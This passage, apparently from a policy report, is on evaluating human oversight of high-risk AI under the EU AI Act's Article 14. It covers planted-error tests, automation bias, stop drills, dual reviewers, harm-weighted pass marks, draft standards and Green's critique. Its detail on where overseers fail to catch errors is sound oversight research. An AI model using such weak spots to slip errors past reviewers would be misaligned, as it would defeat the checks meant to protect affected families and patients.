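
The evaluator could test whether caseworkers understand the system's limits by giving them 40 old housing claims and asking which ones the system probably got wrong. If they do no better than chance, the training has not given them knowledge they can use. Noticing a general decline in the system's performance is a separate skill, which most of the physicians in the heart-sound study lacked.

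Awareness of automation bias is hard to test because people can define it correctly and still not know how much it affects them. A caseworker who thinks she misses 5% of the system's errors, but misses 40% of those an evaluator plants, is aware of automation bias only in a weak sense. Some of the planted errors may have been hard to catch even without automation bias, which the evaluator can check by having her decide similar claims without seeing the system's answer.

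Caseworkers' interpretation of the output takes less work to test. If the screen shows "80% likely to be eligible", the evaluator can ask them how many of 100 such claims would probably turn out to be ineligible. The answer should be about 20 if the scores are accurate. Some caseworkers may think the figure means that the family meets 80% of the conditions, and checking the manual would not reveal this mistake.

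When assessing overrides, the evaluator needs to separate what overseers notice from what they do. Suppose a caseworker privately tells the evaluator that 16 of 20 planted decisions looked wrong, but she overrode only nine of them. Better training in spotting errors wouldn't have helped with the other seven, which she may have let stand because she lacks authority, dislikes the paperwork or fears her manager's reaction.

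A stop-button drill should use a pump connected to a dummy and take place on both day and night shifts. Most hospitals won't run many drills, so the result will be imprecise. Even if nurses succeed in ten out of ten drills, the lower limit of the 95% interval for their success rate is only about 72%. Switching a system off can also be unsafe. If the housing system stops, families could go without a decision, so that drill should continue until caseworkers are deciding urgent claims by hand.

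Article 14(5) requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match from remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. If each reviewer independently misses 20% of false matches, both will miss only 4% (0.20 × 0.20). But if the second reviewer always copies the first, the pair will still miss 20%. An auditor can tell these cases apart by planting false matches and counting how many both reviewers confirm, but not by checking for two signatures.

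### How much testing is enough

Langer and colleagues expect compliance testing to fall between cheap checklists and costly experiments. A checklist is practical for auditors, but it can never be complete, because someone could always add another item, such as one on an overseer's skills or the maximum length of a shift. Experiments may need repeating after updates or staff changes, which adds to their cost. The researchers suggest combining the two, for instance by running an experiment when a checklist doesn't give a clear result.

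Testing only when a checklist gives an unclear result may be a mistake, because a clear result can also be wrong. Cigna, for example, could have ticked "a doctor signs every rejection" without hesitation. It seems better to base the amount of testing on the possible harm, and to use the checklist first to find obvious failures, such as a pump with no way to stop it, that don't need a drill to confirm.

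| What a missed error could do | Evidence beyond the checklist | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cause a short delay that somebody can easily put right | A yearly audit sample of accepted outputs | Allocating places on an evening course that runs every term |
| Cause serious harm that an appeal can partly repair | About 100 planted errors before full use, then monthly checks and audit samples | Deciding housing claims |
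| Kill or permanently injure someone | Several hundred simulated errors, drills on every type of shift, and an automatic safeguard that works without the overseer | Setting painkiller doses |

The amounts are suggestions, but the principle has some support in Article 14, which ties oversight measures to risk, autonomy and context. A system that acts before anyone can review its output should move up a level. At the two higher levels, changes in the system, staff or workload should trigger new tests.

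The objection that testing takes too much time is weaker when deployers share the work. Suppose a checklist takes three hours, while 100 planted housing claims take 100 hours to prepare and seven hours for caseworkers to review. If 50 cities use the same system and share the claims, preparation falls to two hours per city. The cities would have to make some changes to the claims to fit local rules, and keep the claims secret from their caseworkers.

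Langer and colleagues also warn that without concrete standards, virtually any arrangement could count as compliant, especially if auditors let an organisation justify its choices afterwards. The city should therefore set its pass mark before it sees the results. It might require that the caseworker's review lead to less harm than the system alone would cause. It should also decide in advance how much worse one kind of error is than another, because an official who chose that weight after the test could determine the result. In the earlier housing example, review passes if a wrongful refusal counts as five times as bad as a wrongful payment, but fails if it counts as only three times as bad.

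### Official guidance and draft standards

Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), has published a non-binding guide to Article 14. To address automation bias, it recommends a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces wrong outputs so the deployer can see how staff respond. In one example, the system proposes an amount of aid that doesn't fit a family's income, and the official has to notice and correct it. The provider supplies the mode, and the deployer uses it before launch and in training.

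This is a behavioural test, but AESIA sets no pass mark and restricts the mode to test environments because a forced error in live work could cause a real error. The test therefore can't show how well people catch rare errors during ordinary work. For the other four abilities, the guide relies mainly on clear information, training, written procedures and technical controls. It calls for a way to deactivate the system immediately but doesn't recommend timing people in a drill.

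AESIA also generally recommends that a person validate each action of a high-risk system, even when there are many. In its insulin-pump example, a doctor approves or adjusts every dose. A doctor with 200 patients who each need four doses a day would have to review 800 doses daily. At 30 seconds each, that would take six hours and 40 minutes, and the doctor would probably start approving doses out of routine.

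European standards may eventually matter more than national guides. Once the EU has published a harmonised standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider who follows it meets the requirements it covers. Nannini and colleagues describe a January 2026 working draft of prEN 18229-1 that covered logging, transparency and human oversight. By May, the version that the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC sent out for comment, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), covered only logging.

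A separate draft standard, prEN 18229-3, now covers human oversight. Its contents list, in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), includes the time available to react, overload, testing for automation bias and the transition to a safe state. These headings match much of what an evaluator would want to measure, but don't show how demanding the tests are. The draft is mainly for organisations that place systems on the market or put them into service, according to BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework*, so it may do less to improve how a hospital staffs its night shifts.

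DIN, the German standards body, published the draft on 7 August 2026 and gave the public until 7 October to comment. In 2025, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC adopted a faster procedure for their AI standards. Under it, a draft that does well in the public enquiry can skip the final vote, and the committee deals with comments in the next version (CEN and CENELEC, 2025). If the oversight draft takes this route, an objection to a weak test may not change the first edition.

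The international standard ISO/IEC 42105 gives any organisation guidance on human oversight throughout a system's life. ISO's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* lists the standard as in the final steps before publication, although ISO's French page lists it at the approval stage. The standard could help an organisation plan its oversight, but following it would not by itself create a presumption of compliance with the AI Act.

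### Whether oversight must be possible or must succeed

Much of Article 14's wording is about making oversight possible. People must be able to oversee the system, the provider must enable them to do certain things, and oversight "shall aim" to prevent or minimise risks. On this reading, one missed error, or even a month of poor results, doesn't show that the provider broke the law.

But Article 14 also requires that people can oversee the system *effectively*, which depends on what happens when they try. If trained and rested caseworkers with plenty of time catch only 10% of serious errors, it is hard to argue that they can. Success in a test is therefore evidence that effective oversight is possible, even if the law doesn't require success in every case.

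Testing oversight under both ideal and normal conditions can help show who is responsible for a failure. Suppose caseworkers catch 85% of planted errors when they have good training and enough time, but 50% on a normal day. The provider then has a good argument that its system can be overseen, and the city should look at its own training and caseworkers' workload. If they catch only 50% under both conditions, the provider's design is the more likely cause, though the errors may also have been impossible to detect from the file.

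Requiring providers to enable awareness of automation bias may do little to prevent it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act imposes this requirement but does not directly regulate the risk that overseers will follow wrong outputs. They argue that the focus on providers neglects the design and working conditions that cause the bias, and that the requirement will be hard to enforce. The experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues supports their concern, since professionals who had received a warning followed a discriminatory AI as often as a fair one.

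A defender of the Act could reasonably answer that awareness is only one of five abilities, and that a deployer who gives overseers too little time may fail to provide the "necessary support" that Article 26 requires. But a regulator would have to establish how much support is necessary. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that harmonised standards refer to current research on automation bias and on how people work with AI. That would give regulators a firmer basis for judging compliance, provided the standards also require evidence from the overseers concerned.

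### Green's case against relying on overseers

Ben Green doubts that rules like these protect people at all. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveyed 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to do the oversight the policies expect. He also argued that, by assuming people can do it, the policies make it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms. An agency can answer criticism of an algorithm by pointing out that a person makes the final decision, and then blame that person when something goes wrong.

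Green proposes moving the main safeguard from the individual overseer to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that decision and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The agency's case would then be open to democratic review by the public, and the agency could go ahead only with approval. A city would therefore need its planted-error results before it bought the housing system.

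One reply is that overseers sometimes catch mistakes, as hotline workers in Allegheny County seem to have done when their tool displayed wrong scores. This counts against the claim that oversight always fails, but not against Green's demand for evidence, which workers like these might well satisfy. Johann Laux offers another reply in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*. He accepts that overseers are fallible and wants to build institutions that anticipate their failures, much as democracies do with officials. His approach is compatible with Green's but focuses more on improving oversight after adoption.

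The practical objections seem more serious. A public review can become a formality too, and its approval could make a bad system look more legitimate than a caseworker's signature would. Evidence from before adoption also goes out of date, so the approval would need an expiry date. Delaying a system also does harm if officials make more mistakes without it. These are good reasons to limit full reviews to decisions with serious consequences, but they don't justify adopting a system on the assumption that somebody will catch its errors. The AI Act forbids public authorities to use a high-risk system if they find that it is missing from the EU database where registration is required, but registration doesn't show that anyone can oversee the system.

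### When oversight fails its test

An organisation whose oversight fails the test has four main options. It can redesign the oversight, use the system for fewer decisions, add other safeguards or not use the system at all. The housing example shows how a city might compare them. Suppose the system refuses 2,000 of 10,000 claims, including the 200 it gets wrong. Suppose also that caseworkers without AI get 8% of claims wrong, and that half of these errors are wrongful refusals and half are wrongful payments. A wrongful refusal again counts as five times as bad as a wrongful payment.

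| Arrangement | Wrongful refusals | Wrongful payments | Units of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| System alone | 200 | 0 | 1,000 |
| One caseworker reviews every decision | 80 | 490 | 890 |
| A colleague also checks each override | 80 | 120 | 520 |
| The system only grants claims, and caseworkers decide the other 2,000 themselves | 80 | 80 | 480 |
| Caseworkers decide everything without AI | 400 | 400 | 2,400 |

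Redesigning the review or narrowing the system's use roughly halves the harm compared with using the system alone. The difference between the two is too small to matter, especially as the claims that the system refuses are probably harder than average. Not using the system is the worst option here because the caseworkers make so many mistakes without it. Not using it could be the best option if the system were less accurate or the caseworkers were better.

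Other safeguards can limit the harm from errors that overseers miss. The city could keep paying families while they appeal, and a pump's maker could set a maximum dose that the AI system cannot exceed. When an error can cause harm within seconds, such a limit would probably help more than further training for overseers.

A lower total doesn't make every arrangement acceptable. If the remaining errors fall mainly on one ethnic group, the city can't excuse unlawful discrimination by pointing to the families it helped. It would have to correct the system or stop using it for those decisions.

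Whether to keep using a system may not be entirely the deployer's choice. Article 26, as reproduced in European Commission guidance, requires deployers to suspend a system if they have reason to consider that using it as instructed may present a risk, as defined in the Act, to health, safety or fundamental rights. They must also inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. A poor detection rate won't always meet that condition, since the missed errors may be minor or another safeguard may catch them. But if nurses following a pump's instructions repeatedly fail to stop an overdose in time, the hospital would have a strong reason to suspend use of the pump, even if no patient has yet been harmed.
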